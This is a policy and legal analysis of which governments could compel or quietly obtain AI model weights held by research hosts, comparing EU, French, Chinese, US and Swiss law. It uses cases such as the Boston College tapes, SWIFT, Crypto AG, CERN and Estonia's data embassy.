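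This power is much less secret than a warrant. The government must publish a notice of each final order, though it can leave out sensitive details, and the order must explain how to seek judicial review. The Act doesn't normally require parties to notify the government of asset deals, but a host could do so voluntarily before the weights arrive and get a decision then.

### The European Commission's power over developers

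Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. If that isn't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. The Commission can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording probably extends to weights, although it doesn't mention them.

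Both articles apply to the provider, the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A host that only studies someone else's model is not a provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, an organisation that modifies a model can become a provider, but generally only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power it took to train the original. A research host's fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of that.

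The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. There is no well-known case of the Commission using Article 92 to obtain a model's weights.

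A deposit could still make an evaluation easier. If a California developer has placed weights with a host in Lyon, the Commission could press the developer to let Commission experts use that copy. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, who might include the host's own scientists. The host could decline to help, since the legal duty would fall on the developer, but a developer facing a fine might ask the host to cooperate.

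### Prosecutors and requisitions in EU countries

Police and prosecutors in every EU country can seize evidence under national law. The e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, adds a way to obtain it across borders. A judge in Poland, for example, can order a service provider in the Netherlands to produce stored data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. An order for content normally requires a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Dutch authorities usually get notice and can object on limited grounds.

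The regulation's definition of content includes almost any digital data, so weights could fit. It is less clear whether a research host is a service provider. That definition includes online services that store data for users, if storage is a defining part of the service. Under EU law, such services are normally provided for payment, remotely and at a customer's request. A host that charges developers for storage and lets scientists log in from home looks like a service provider, but one that charges nothing and keeps its experiments on offline machines probably isn't. The Polish judge could still ask Dutch authorities to seize the weights from the second host under a European Investigation Order.

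The judge can also delay telling the person whose data the order concerns, and the provider must keep the order confidential. If an order conflicts with the law of a non-EU country, the provider can object, and a court in the issuing country must review the objection. A host could use this process if a US export letter barred it from sending the weights to Poland.

France has a broader power. Since a 2023 reform, Article L. 2212-1 of its Defence Code has let the government requisition people, goods and services to counter a current or foreseeable threat to essential national activities, the population or French territory. The government can also requisition them to meet France's international defence commitments. The cabinet approves the requisition by decree. The measures must be strictly proportionate to the threat, and France must pay compensation.

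France's requisition power clearly covers a host's processors and engineers. Whether weights are "goods" is less certain, but the government could avoid that question by requisitioning the facility's services and having its staff run the model. The host could challenge the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which can suspend it quickly in urgent cases. France would be more likely to use this power in a war or a severe crisis than to get a slightly better model.

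If French intelligence wanted the weights in secret, it would use a different law, the Internal Security Code. This lets agencies copy data stored on a computer if the prime minister authorises it after an independent commission gives its opinion. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Act doesn't protect a host against such copying.

### What China could demand

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep its secrets. Lawyers disagree about the article's legal effect on its own. It specifies no order or penalty, and some read it as a general statement of duty. But other articles let intelligence agencies request help, inspect materials and requisition premises, and let the state impose up to 15 days' detention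 on people who obstruct them.

The clearest basis for demanding weights from a host in Shanghai is Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law, which requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. The law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which includes weights. The agencies need only internal approval. A host could in theory sue, but Chinese courts don't hear challenges to acts of state such as national defence, and a suit against the security services seems very unlikely to succeed.

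Article 7 applies to Chinese citizens and states no territorial limit, so intelligence officers could cite it to a Chinese researcher working in London. The researcher might not comply, and stealing the weights would be a crime under British law. Requiring at least two people to copy the weights is a better response than excluding Chinese scientists, because a government can pressure staff of any nationality.

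Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval from Chinese authorities. An organisation that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence. A host would therefore need approval to give American prosecutors weights stored in Shanghai, but the article doesn't limit demands by Chinese agencies.

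A Chinese developer might also need permission to deposit weights abroad. China already requires licences to export some AI technologies, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, July 2026) described reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. Such controls would increase demand for research hosts, because scientists abroad could no longer download the newest Chinese models. But the controls could also stop Chinese developers from sending weights to those hosts.

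### Does the EU's Data Act protect a host?

The EU's closest equivalent to China's Article 36 is Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It requires cloud providers to take "all adequate" measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would conflict with EU or national law.

An order based on a treaty, such as a mutual legal assistance agreement, can be recognised in the EU. Without a treaty, a provider whose compliance would risk such a conflict can transfer the data only if three conditions hold:

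- The foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to explain why it is proportionate.
- A foreign court can review the provider's objection.
- That court can take account of interests that EU law protects, such as trade secrets.

The provider can ask a national authority whether an order meets these conditions. If the authority says no, or doesn't answer within a month, the provider may reject the demand on that ground. The provider must also tell the customer about the demand before complying, except where secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

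Article 32 of the Data Act probably doesn't cover a typical research host. The Act defines a data processing service as one that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources, with minimal involvement by the provider. A host that negotiates every deposit, vets each scientist and keeps its machines offline is almost the opposite, though one that offered remote accounts on a large shared cluster would be closer to the definition. If the host rents its servers from a cloud company, Article 32 applies to that company.

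Article 32 applies to a covered host only if handing over the weights would conflict with another law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation might sometimes be that law. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. If people could extract personal data from the weights, a host would have to treat the weights at least partly as personal data. Article 48 of the regulation restricts disclosing such data to foreign authorities without a treaty.

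### A US subpoena for weights in Lyon

Suppose a Boston institute holds a California developer's weights at its facility in Lyon, and its Boston staff can copy them. A federal grand jury subpoenas the institute for a copy. A 1968 French statute, expanded in 1980, forbids the transfer. Under the statute, sending technical or commercial information abroad for use as evidence in foreign proceedings is a crime unless a treaty allows it.

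The institute's best option is usually to ask prosecutors to get the weights from the developer. The developer's copy is in California, so nobody needs to break French law. This doesn't work if only the host has what prosecutors want, such as a version that a visiting researcher fine-tuned.

Otherwise the institute can report the subpoena to SISSE, the French economic security office, which should give an opinion within a month on whether the statute applies. A US court's secrecy order could forbid that report, so the institute may need the court's permission first. The institute can also ask prosecutors to use the legal assistance treaty between France and the United States, under which a French judge would obtain the weights and could set conditions. In a civil lawsuit, the equivalent is a request under the Hague Evidence Convention. Both routes are lawful in France but can take months.

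If prosecutors insist on the subpoena, the institute can ask the US judge to quash or narrow it. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the French statute doesn't remove a US court's power to order production. Judges weigh the importance of the evidence, how specific the request is, where the information originated, whether the requesting side could get it another way, and both countries' interests. The weights' Californian origin would count against the institute, but it could argue that prosecutors can get them from the developer, which also has a copy. With French approval, the institute could also offer an inspection in Lyon instead of a copy.

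If the judge still orders production, the institute has to choose which law to break. The French statute's maximum penalty is six months in prison and an €18,000 fine, or €90,000 for an organisation. French courts have rarely applied it; in the best-known case, from 2007, they fined a lawyer €10,000. A US judge can keep adding contempt fines until the institute complies, as happened to the Bank of Nova Scotia. An institute with its headquarters and bank accounts in Boston would therefore probably send the weights. A separate French foundation, with no American assets and no staff in Boston who could copy the file, would have much more reason to refuse.

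## Does a government laboratory or a university make a safer host?

A university is usually the safer host if the developer's main worry is the government, because officials have to demand weights from a university, whereas a government laboratory already holds them for the state. But a university's promise of confidentiality won't stop a subpoena, as Boston College found, and officials can also put pressure on a university through its federal grants. A government laboratory gives better protection against private litigants.

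### What an agency can do with a copy it already holds

Suppose a developer deposits weights with a federal laboratory for safety research. Two years later, a defence agency wants to try the model on intelligence reports. The agency doesn't need a subpoena, a warrant or the Defense Production Act, because one official can simply ask another, and the developer may never hear about it.

A host's purpose can also change openly. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and refocused it on national security and American competitiveness. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute that February. A developer that deposited weights with either institute in 2024 would have had a host with different priorities a year later.

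Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network early in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, researchers had spent Venado's first year on subjects such as materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. After the move, its work shifted to national security, including the ageing of plutonium. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model.

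OpenAI had agreed to this, so nobody broke a promise. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the model was for scientists at Los Alamos and two other national laboratories, not for outside researchers studying it. Venado is probably the closest public example of a government machine holding closed frontier weights. A model on a classified network can't depend on OpenAI's public servers, so the weights are presumably inside the network, though the public announcements don't specify who controls the keys.

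A March 2025 executive order also encourages agencies to share unclassified records and software with each other, mainly to find waste and fraud. That August the tax authority gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. A federal judge found this unlawful in November, three months after immigration officials had received the addresses. Tax records have some of the strongest confidentiality protections in federal law, much stronger than those for model weights.

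### Trade secrets and public requests

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. But the Act punishes only disclosure, so an agency that ran a deposited model for a new purpose could argue that it had disclosed nothing. The Act is also written for federal officers and employees, and it may not apply to staff at the national laboratories run by contractors, which include Los Alamos and most of the others.

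A developer can't sue under the Act. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can only ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. To do that, the developer has to know about the decision.

A cooperative research and development agreement, the standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and a company, adds some protection. By statute, the laboratory must not disclose trade secrets it obtains from the company under the agreement. It can also keep the results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. After that, findings about how the model works could become public, though the weights would stay protected. The government usually gets a free licence to use inventions from the project, which might include a new method of fine-tuning the weights but not weights that existed beforehand.

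The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The main case on this exemption is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

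Weights would easily meet this test if the agency had given a written assurance. A journalist might still obtain parts of the deposit agreement or emails about it. The exemption doesn't apply to Congress, so a committee could ask the agency for the weights.

A federal host can resist subpoenas from other outsiders in a way that no private host can. Under *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), an agency can forbid its employees to comply with a subpoena until its lawyers approve. A copyright plaintiff who wanted the weights would have to ask the agency and, if it refused, challenge the refusal in federal court. A subpoena from a state court would usually fail, because states can't give orders to the federal government.

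### How the American and British institutes test models

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

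A developer that accepts these terms has therefore already agreed to some sharing between agencies, and it would have trouble claiming compensation for it, as Monsanto did with its later data.

The terms of an agreement can also change. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A developer that dislikes the new terms can withdraw a model it provides through an API, but if it has deposited the weights, it has to ask for them back.

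CAISI also answers to the commerce secretary, who restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 after the government learned of Amazon's research. If Commerce hosted the weights, its own researchers would produce such findings, and the department could use them to restrict the model.

Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can evaluate national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. This is the best reason to choose a government host. A chemist with a security clearance can check a model's advice on nerve agents against classified research, which most university scientists can't see.

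Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the British institute described developers as giving it "deep system access" in 2025. Such access need not mean that the institute holds the model weights. There is no public evidence that either institute holds the closed weights of a frontier model, though both can download open-weight ones.

If the British institute did hold closed weights, it could pass them to GCHQ without a warrant. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to the intelligence services for their work without breaching any duty of confidence. A British university could use the same law to hand over weights voluntarily, but it could also refuse and make GCHQ get a warrant. A civil servant at the institute would be unlikely to refuse if the minister approved of the request.

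### The Boston College interviews

American researchers have no general right to withhold confidential material from a court. Many states have laws that protect journalists' sources, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that these generally don't cover academics and wouldn't apply in federal court. Federal certificates of confidentiality protect the identities of people in health studies, not model weights. Boston College, a private university, had promised confidentiality to people interviewed about the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland, but the promise gave little protection when British police sought the interviews.

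The college's Belfast Project began in 2001 under the journalist Ed Moloney, whose team interviewed former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and other paramilitary groups. *In re: Request from the United Kingdom* (Lynch, 2012), the first of two appeals court opinions, recounts that the college's librarian warned Moloney beforehand that the college might not be able to refuse a court order. Moloney's contract therefore required him to promise confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows". The forms that interviewees signed left those words out and let them control the release of their interviews until they died. The organisers had planned to keep copies in Belfast too, but decided that only the United States was safe.

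In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with Brendan Hughes and another man, both of whom had since died. News reports then revealed that Dolours Price, a former IRA member, had spoken to academics at a Boston-area university. Police in Northern Ireland were investigating the 1972 abduction and murder of Jean McConville, and Britain asked for the tapes under its legal assistance treaty with the United States. In May 2011 the college received subpoenas for the interviews with Hughes and Price. A second set in August demanded any other interviews with information about McConville.

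The college handed over Hughes's interviews without objecting, because his confidentiality terms had ended when he died. It asked a judge to quash the other subpoenas. The judge refused, read the interviews privately, and ordered the college to produce Price's interviews and 85 others. The college appealed only the order to produce the 85.

Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, who had conducted many of the interviews, kept trying to block the handover of Price's interviews but lost in July 2012. Lynch held that the Constitution doesn't protect researchers from having to break a promise of confidentiality in a criminal investigation, and that the treaty gave private people no right to challenge the request. She called the situation "clearly avoidable". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2013.

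The college did better in its own appeal. In the second opinion, Torruella (2013) rejected both the government's argument that judges must enforce a treaty subpoena automatically and the college's request for a stricter test for academic research. But even under the ordinary relevance test, he found that only 11 of the 85 interviews, from seven people, had anything to do with McConville's death. The trial judge had ordered the release of 42 interviews with one person, only two of which were relevant.

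The police obtained Hughes's interviews, those 11 interviews, and the transcripts of Price's. BBC News' *Boston College project* reported the handover of Price's transcripts after her death in 2013. The police later obtained the tapes of Winston Rea, a former loyalist prisoner. Rea had gone as far as the European Court of Human Rights to try to stop them, according to The Irish Times' *Judges lift injunction against Boston tapes interview*.

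McIntyre had also recorded his own memories, and the police asked for those in 2015. The Judicial Communications Office's *Boston Tapes Application Dismissed* (2018) lists several errors in the request, including a wrong date of birth and a robbery conviction unsupported by evidence. A US court still ordered parts of the interviews released. A Belfast court stored them for about five years while McIntyre fought the case. In April 2024, judges ruled that the police could have them on the 26th, which left him a few days to appeal (BBC News, *Boston College*).

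Prosecutors charged Ivor Bell, a former IRA leader, over McConville's murder, but a court ruled the tapes inadmissible and acquitted him in 2019, according to The Heights, the college's student newspaper. The college had already offered in 2014 to return interviews to anyone who asked, TheJournal.ie (2014) reported.

A developer would be in a stronger position than the interviewees, who had signed over ownership of their tapes to the college, because it would still own its trade secrets and could go to court to protect them. But the relevance test, which kept 74 interviews from the police, would help a developer much less, because a judge can't separate out a relevant portion of a model's weights and leave a useful model behind. The case also shows that a host may stop contesting a demand before the depositor wants it to.

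### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a working example of academic hosting. It lets scientists examine and change the internal calculations of models that are too large for most of them to run. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists open-weight models such as Llama-3.1-405B, whose weights officials have no reason to demand. But a host for closed weights might well have a similar structure, which would expose several institutions to government demands.

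Northeastern University, a private university in Boston, develops NDIF. The models run on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a public university, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at Illinois operates Delta. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, funds both NDIF and Delta.

If a developer deposited closed weights with NDIF, a prosecutor could serve a subpoena on the University of Illinois, which has the machines, or on Northeastern University if its engineers could copy the file. NDIF's computing service is open to researchers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. If it hosted closed weights, NDIF would also need to check researchers' nationality whenever deemed-export rules required it.

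Public-records law would apply at Illinois but not at Northeastern. Taking federal money doesn't open a private university's files to the public, since the Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that a private grantee's data aren't agency records unless the agency obtains them. Illinois law exempts trade secrets if the company claimed confidentiality when it supplied them and disclosure would cause it competitive harm. It also exempts research materials that faculty members use. The weights should qualify under at least one of these exemptions, but exemptions vary by state, so a developer would need to check them before choosing a public university.

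Even a good exemption from public-records law can take years to defend. In 2011 a campaign group asked the University of Virginia for the emails of Michael Mann, a climate scientist who had worked there. In 2014 the state's supreme court let the university withhold them. A developer would also struggle to win damages from a public university that leaked the weights, because states are largely immune from such claims in federal court.

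### Grants, visas and the cost of refusing

The government can put pressure on a university without mentioning the weights. NSF announced a $9 million grant for NDIF, but had committed only about $6.2 million of it by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. That left nearly a third still to come:

$9.0 million − $6.2 million = $2.8 million.

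Federal grant rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, if the award's terms allow it. An official who wanted a university's cooperation could rely on the director's worry about losing the next grant payment.

In 2025 the Trump administration used research money in this way on a much larger scale. In March it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts at Columbia University over its handling of antisemitism. Columbia settled in July, agreeing to pay more than $220 million and accept outside monitoring, and got most of its funding back. After Harvard refused demands about its admissions, hiring and governance, the administration froze more than $2 billion in funding. In September a federal judge ruled that the freeze was illegal retaliation for protected speech and that the administration had ignored the procedures in civil rights law. The government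 appealed in December.

Other universities can't count on winning as Harvard did. In August 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to send most challenges to cancelled health research grants to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to restore a grant. Harvard won partly because it showed that the government was punishing it for its views. A host that lost a grant after refusing to hand over weights might find the motive much harder to prove. Harvard also had an endowment of more than $50 billion to draw on during the lawsuit.

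Foreign students give the government more leverage over universities. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security tried to stop Harvard from enrolling its roughly 6,800 foreign students, over a quarter of the student body. A judge blocked this within a day. But an AI laboratory is especially vulnerable to visa threats, since more than half of American doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas.

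This leverage applies to the whole university, so its president might give up one deposited model to protect the medical school's grants, even if the scientists running the host wanted to fight. But a university has its own lawyers, and its professors can object publicly if officials pressure it. Officials who want the weights also have to persuade or compel someone outside the government, which gives the developer a chance to learn of the demand.

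### An independent non-profit

An independent non-profit can avoid several of these problems. State public-records laws generally don't cover a private institute that does no government work. If it takes no federal grants, officials can't pressure it by canceling them, and it has no unrelated programs, such as a medical school or athletics, to protect. Its founders can write a charter that limits it to studying deposited models and hire staff who accept that purpose. In theory, this makes it the most attractive type of host for a developer worried about pressure from its own government.

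A small institute might not have enough money to keep resisting government demands. A single appeal could use up its annual legal budget, and one or two donors could decide whether it goes on fighting. If most of its money came from AI companies, it might defend the weights well but be reluctant to publish research that embarrassed its funders. It would also still depend on the federal government for foreign staff's visas and for the tax-exempt status that matters to its donors. A developer could pay for the institute's defence against a demand, but the institute would still have to comply with a valid subpoena or warrant.

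## Would a neutral country or a treaty put a host out of reach?

Neither a neutral country nor a treaty would put a host fully out of reach, but both can stop a foreign government from getting the weights quietly. Swiss law makes it a crime for a host in Geneva to answer many American subpoenas directly, and a treaty can keep even the Swiss police out of the building. But a host needs chips, software, bank accounts and staff. The US government can cut off most of these without entering the building, as it began doing to the International Criminal Court in October 2026.

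Political neutrality means staying out of other countries' wars. It doesn't limit the country's own police or stop the country from helping foreign prosecutors. It can even be a disadvantage, since Switzerland wasn't among the close US allies that the now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule exempted. People who argue for a neutral host often confuse political neutrality with two legal protections that don't depend on it.

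Protective domestic laws restrict what people in a country may give to foreign officials. Some countries that aren't neutral, such as France, also have these laws, and a parliament can repeal them. Immunity under international law goes further because it binds the host country itself. The most useful form for protecting weights is inviolability, which bars a state from entering premises or searching archives without consent.

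### Why a Swiss host can't simply answer a subpoena

In 1935 a Gestapo agent lured Berthold Jacob, a German Jew, into a trap and abducted him from Switzerland to Germany. Fischer and Hondius (2022), in *Article 271 (1) of the Swiss Criminal Code*, trace Article 271 to the emergency decree that followed. The article punishes anyone who does a public authority's work for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison.

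This covers more than foreign agents. Gathering evidence is a court's job in Switzerland, so someone who collects documents for a foreign court can commit the offence, even if the documents are in his own files. The chairman of a Swiss asset manager, Swisspartners, gave the US Justice Department 109 customer files while negotiating an agreement to avoid prosecution. In November 2021 the Swiss Supreme Court upheld his punishment, because the files contained other people's information and weren't at his "free disposal".

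A foundation in Geneva that received a subpoena in someone else's American lawsuit would have to refer the plaintiff to the Swiss courts. If the foundation were a party to the lawsuit, it could produce documents directly only if they were at its free disposal and refusing would weaken its case but not bring a penalty such as contempt. Deposited weights belong to the developer, so they probably aren't at the foundation's free disposal unless the developer agrees.

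A US court order does not excuse a violation of Article 271, which carries a maximum fine of 540,000 francs, according to Reeves, Schneider and Vasella (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. The law firm Vischer advises Swiss hosting companies to refer foreign authorities to official channels as a general rule. Prosecutions are rare, with Fischer and Hondius counting only 35 sanctions between 1976 and 2017, but most directors would still want to avoid the risk.

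Article 271 applies only to acts on Swiss territory. If an engineer in Boston can log in and download the weights from Geneva, a US court can order her to do so, and it is unclear whether that would count as acting in Switzerland. A colleague in Geneva who prepared the file for her would run a greater risk, because some Swiss scholars think substantial preparation is enough.

Article 273 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (admin.ch), on industrial espionage, makes it a crime to give a trade secret to a foreign authority, organisation or company. Weights are a trade secret, but Swiss lawyers generally read the article as covering only secrets with some connection to Switzerland. The weights of a California developer with no Swiss business might not have that connection.

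US judges can order production despite either article, as they can despite the French statute, so the articles protect a host best if it has no American assets or staff.

### What the Swiss authorities can do themselves

Suppose US prosecutors want a model that a visiting researcher fine-tuned in Geneva, and the host has the only copy. The Justice Department can ask the Swiss government for it under a 1973 treaty. Swiss prosecutors will generally compel the host only if the suspected conduct is also a crime in Switzerland. If it is, they can order the host to produce the file or seize it themselves.

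The host has 30 days to appeal against the decision to send seized material abroad. According to Baker McKenzie's *Data disclosure requirements*, the foreign authority receives the material after the assistance proceedings end. The treaty also limits the use of the evidence to the offence in the request, so prosecutors couldn't properly pass the weights to the Pentagon. The developer may have no appeal of its own, because Swiss courts usually hear only the person whose premises or files the authorities searched.

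The Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention* notes that Swiss law sometimes allows officials to send electronic traffic data abroad before the proceedings end, which could include researchers' connection records. The Swiss email company Proton could refuse requests from French police, but in 2021 the police sought help through official channels, and Proton had to obey the resulting Swiss order to log a French climate activist's internet address.

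Swiss agencies can also act for their own purposes. The Intelligence Service Act, in force since 2017, allows the intelligence service to search premises and break into computers to counter threats such as terrorism and espionage. The Federal Administrative Court must approve the operation, and the defence minister must then clear it after consulting two other ministers. The constitution also lets the government issue emergency orders without waiting for parliament, as it did during the rescue of Credit Suisse in March 2023. The army can requisition property during active service.

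Swiss bank secrecy has given way to American pressure before, and it mattered far more to Switzerland than a single research host would. In February 2009, US prosecutors were threatening to indict UBS, the country's largest bank, for helping Americans evade tax. The Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS to hand over data on fewer than 300 customers immediately, although some were still appealing. The Swiss Supreme Court later ruled the order lawful because the bank's collapse would have endangered the economy. In 2010, parliament approved a separate agreement covering about 4,450 accounts, which a court had blocked.

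A country's law can also change after a host moves there. In 2025 Proton said it would move most of its servers out of Switzerland because of proposed surveillance rules, starting with the servers for its AI chatbot.

### How the US Treasury lost and regained SWIFT's data

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is an example of what moving data out of the United States can achieve. In 2001 it kept copies of the messages at data centres in the Netherlands and Virginia.

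After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began serving subpoenas on SWIFT's American arm for records that might help trace terrorists' money. These were administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval. The Treasury's *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (2007) confirms that SWIFT supplied the data under compulsion. The programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in June 2006. A year later the Treasury promised the EU that it would use the data only against terrorism and delete it after a certain period.

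SWIFT then redesigned its network, and on 1 January 2010 it began operating a new Swiss centre alongside the two existing ones. SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that messages within Europe have since stayed in its European centres. The Treasury could still serve subpoenas in Virginia, but much of the data it wanted was no longer there.

EU governments had anticipated this and signed an interim agreement with the United States on 30 November 2009. The European Parliament rejected it on 11 February 2010, and according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2010), no data was ever transferred under it. A second agreement added safeguards, including a check of each request by Europol, the EU's police agency. It took effect on 1 August, so the Treasury had no access to the European data for seven months.

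Swiss neutrality did little to change the terms on which the US Treasury got SWIFT's data. The Swiss centre let SWIFT keep a second copy outside the United States, and the 2010 agreement covers data stored in the EU. The European Parliament had far more effect. The Treasury had been getting the data in secret on its own authority, and after Parliament intervened it needed a public treaty that limited how the data could be used.

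A research host can't expect quite the same result. The EU had its own reasons to restore access, since the Commission considered European police the main beneficiaries of the leads. European governments would gain much less from giving a California developer's weights to an American agency. But moving the payment data out of Virginia hurt the programme because the Treasury constantly needed new data. An agency needs to copy a model's weights only once, and moving them abroad afterwards doesn't take that copy away.

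### Crypto AG and the risk of secret ownership

Governments can also get around a neutral country's laws by secretly controlling a company there. Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, partly because customers trusted a Swiss supplier. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages.

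The West Germans left in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020. That November, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993 and had later benefited from it.

Iran had arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He knew nothing about the CIA's ownership, but after his release he publicly raised suspicions about the machines. Swiss police investigated but found no proof.

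A developer can learn more about a research host than Crypto's customers could learn about their supplier. It can ask who funds the foundation, who appoints the board and who has administrator rights, and it can send its own engineers to inspect the machines. These checks would make secret ownership harder, but an intelligence service might need to recruit only one administrator to get the weights.

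### What immunity gives CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has much stronger protection than a Swiss foundation because it is an intergovernmental organisation. Its site crosses the border, so it has agreements with both Switzerland and France. Officials from either country need the director-general's consent to enter. CERN's archives are inviolable, including documents it holds for others. This wording would help with deposited weights, which still belong to the developer.

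If a laboratory with the same status held the weights, Swiss prosecutors couldn't seize them for the US Justice Department and would have to ask the director-general to hand them over voluntarily. The Swiss intelligence service couldn't lawfully gain access either.

The same immunity would normally prevent the developer from suing the laboratory in a Swiss court for leaking the weights, so the developer would need an arbitration clause in the deposit agreement. The laboratory could also waive its immunity without the developer's permission unless the agreement forbade it.

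The member states of a treaty organization have a say in who does research there. In November 2024, CERN's council ended the laboratory's cooperation with Russia because of the war in Ukraine. The decision affected several hundred scientists at Russian institutes. Governments that jointly owned an AI laboratory could similarly exclude researchers from a rival country. They could also press the director-general to share a model with them.

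Creating such an organisation takes years. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, adopted a resolution supporting a European physics laboratory in June 1950, and the treaty creating CERN took effect in September 1954. A model deposited at the start of a similar process would be obsolete by the end.

Switzerland offers a faster way to get some of the same protection. It can grant immunity by agreement to certain bodies that aren't intergovernmental organisations, as it did in 2009 for Gavi, a foundation that funds vaccines in poor countries. But Gavi has governments and UN agencies on its board, and a small institute with only private funders would be less likely to qualify.

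The EU could also use one of its own bodies as the host. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers with member states, already has the EU's privileges and immunities, including inviolable archives. If it held the weights, national police couldn't lawfully search those archives without permission. But the EU and the participating governments would control the host, so a developer worried about those governments would gain little.

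### Could a host use a data embassy?

A data embassy is a facility where one country stores its data in another country under diplomatic-style protection. Estonia wanted copies of its government records abroad in case of an attack, but it wasn't sure that the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on diplomatic immunity, would cover servers. Laura Kask, who worked on the project, said Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*.

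Estonia therefore made a separate agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017, seven months after the two countries had signed a memorandum on the subject. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) contains the text:

- Luxembourg's officials can't enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency such as a fire.
- Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process.
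- The stored data count as Estonia's archives, so Luxembourg can't search or requisition them.
- Three arbitrators settle any dispute that the countries can't resolve themselves.
- Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then return everything to Estonia.

Luxembourg launched a similar arrangement with Monaco in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

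A research institute couldn't sign such an agreement, because it isn't a state. It would need a government to sponsor it, and under the Estonian model the weights would count as that government's archives. If Estonia sponsored a host in Luxembourg, Estonia would decide who entered, and Luxembourg's police couldn't search the servers without Estonia's consent. The developer would then be exposed to demands from Estonia instead of Luxembourg.

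The agreement also gives individuals no immunity, so Luxembourg's police could question an engineer at home even though they couldn't enter the server room. The agreement limits the premises to hosting Estonian data and systems, so a facility where foreign scientists run experiments on a private company's model would need broader terms.

### How inviolability fails

A host country can break its promise, and a court may take years to respond. In July 2016, Slovenian police searched the country's central bank during a criminal investigation and seized computers and documents, including files belonging to the European Central Bank's archives. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Slovenia had broken EU law in December 2020, more than four years later. If the police had seized model weights, they could have used the weights throughout that time.

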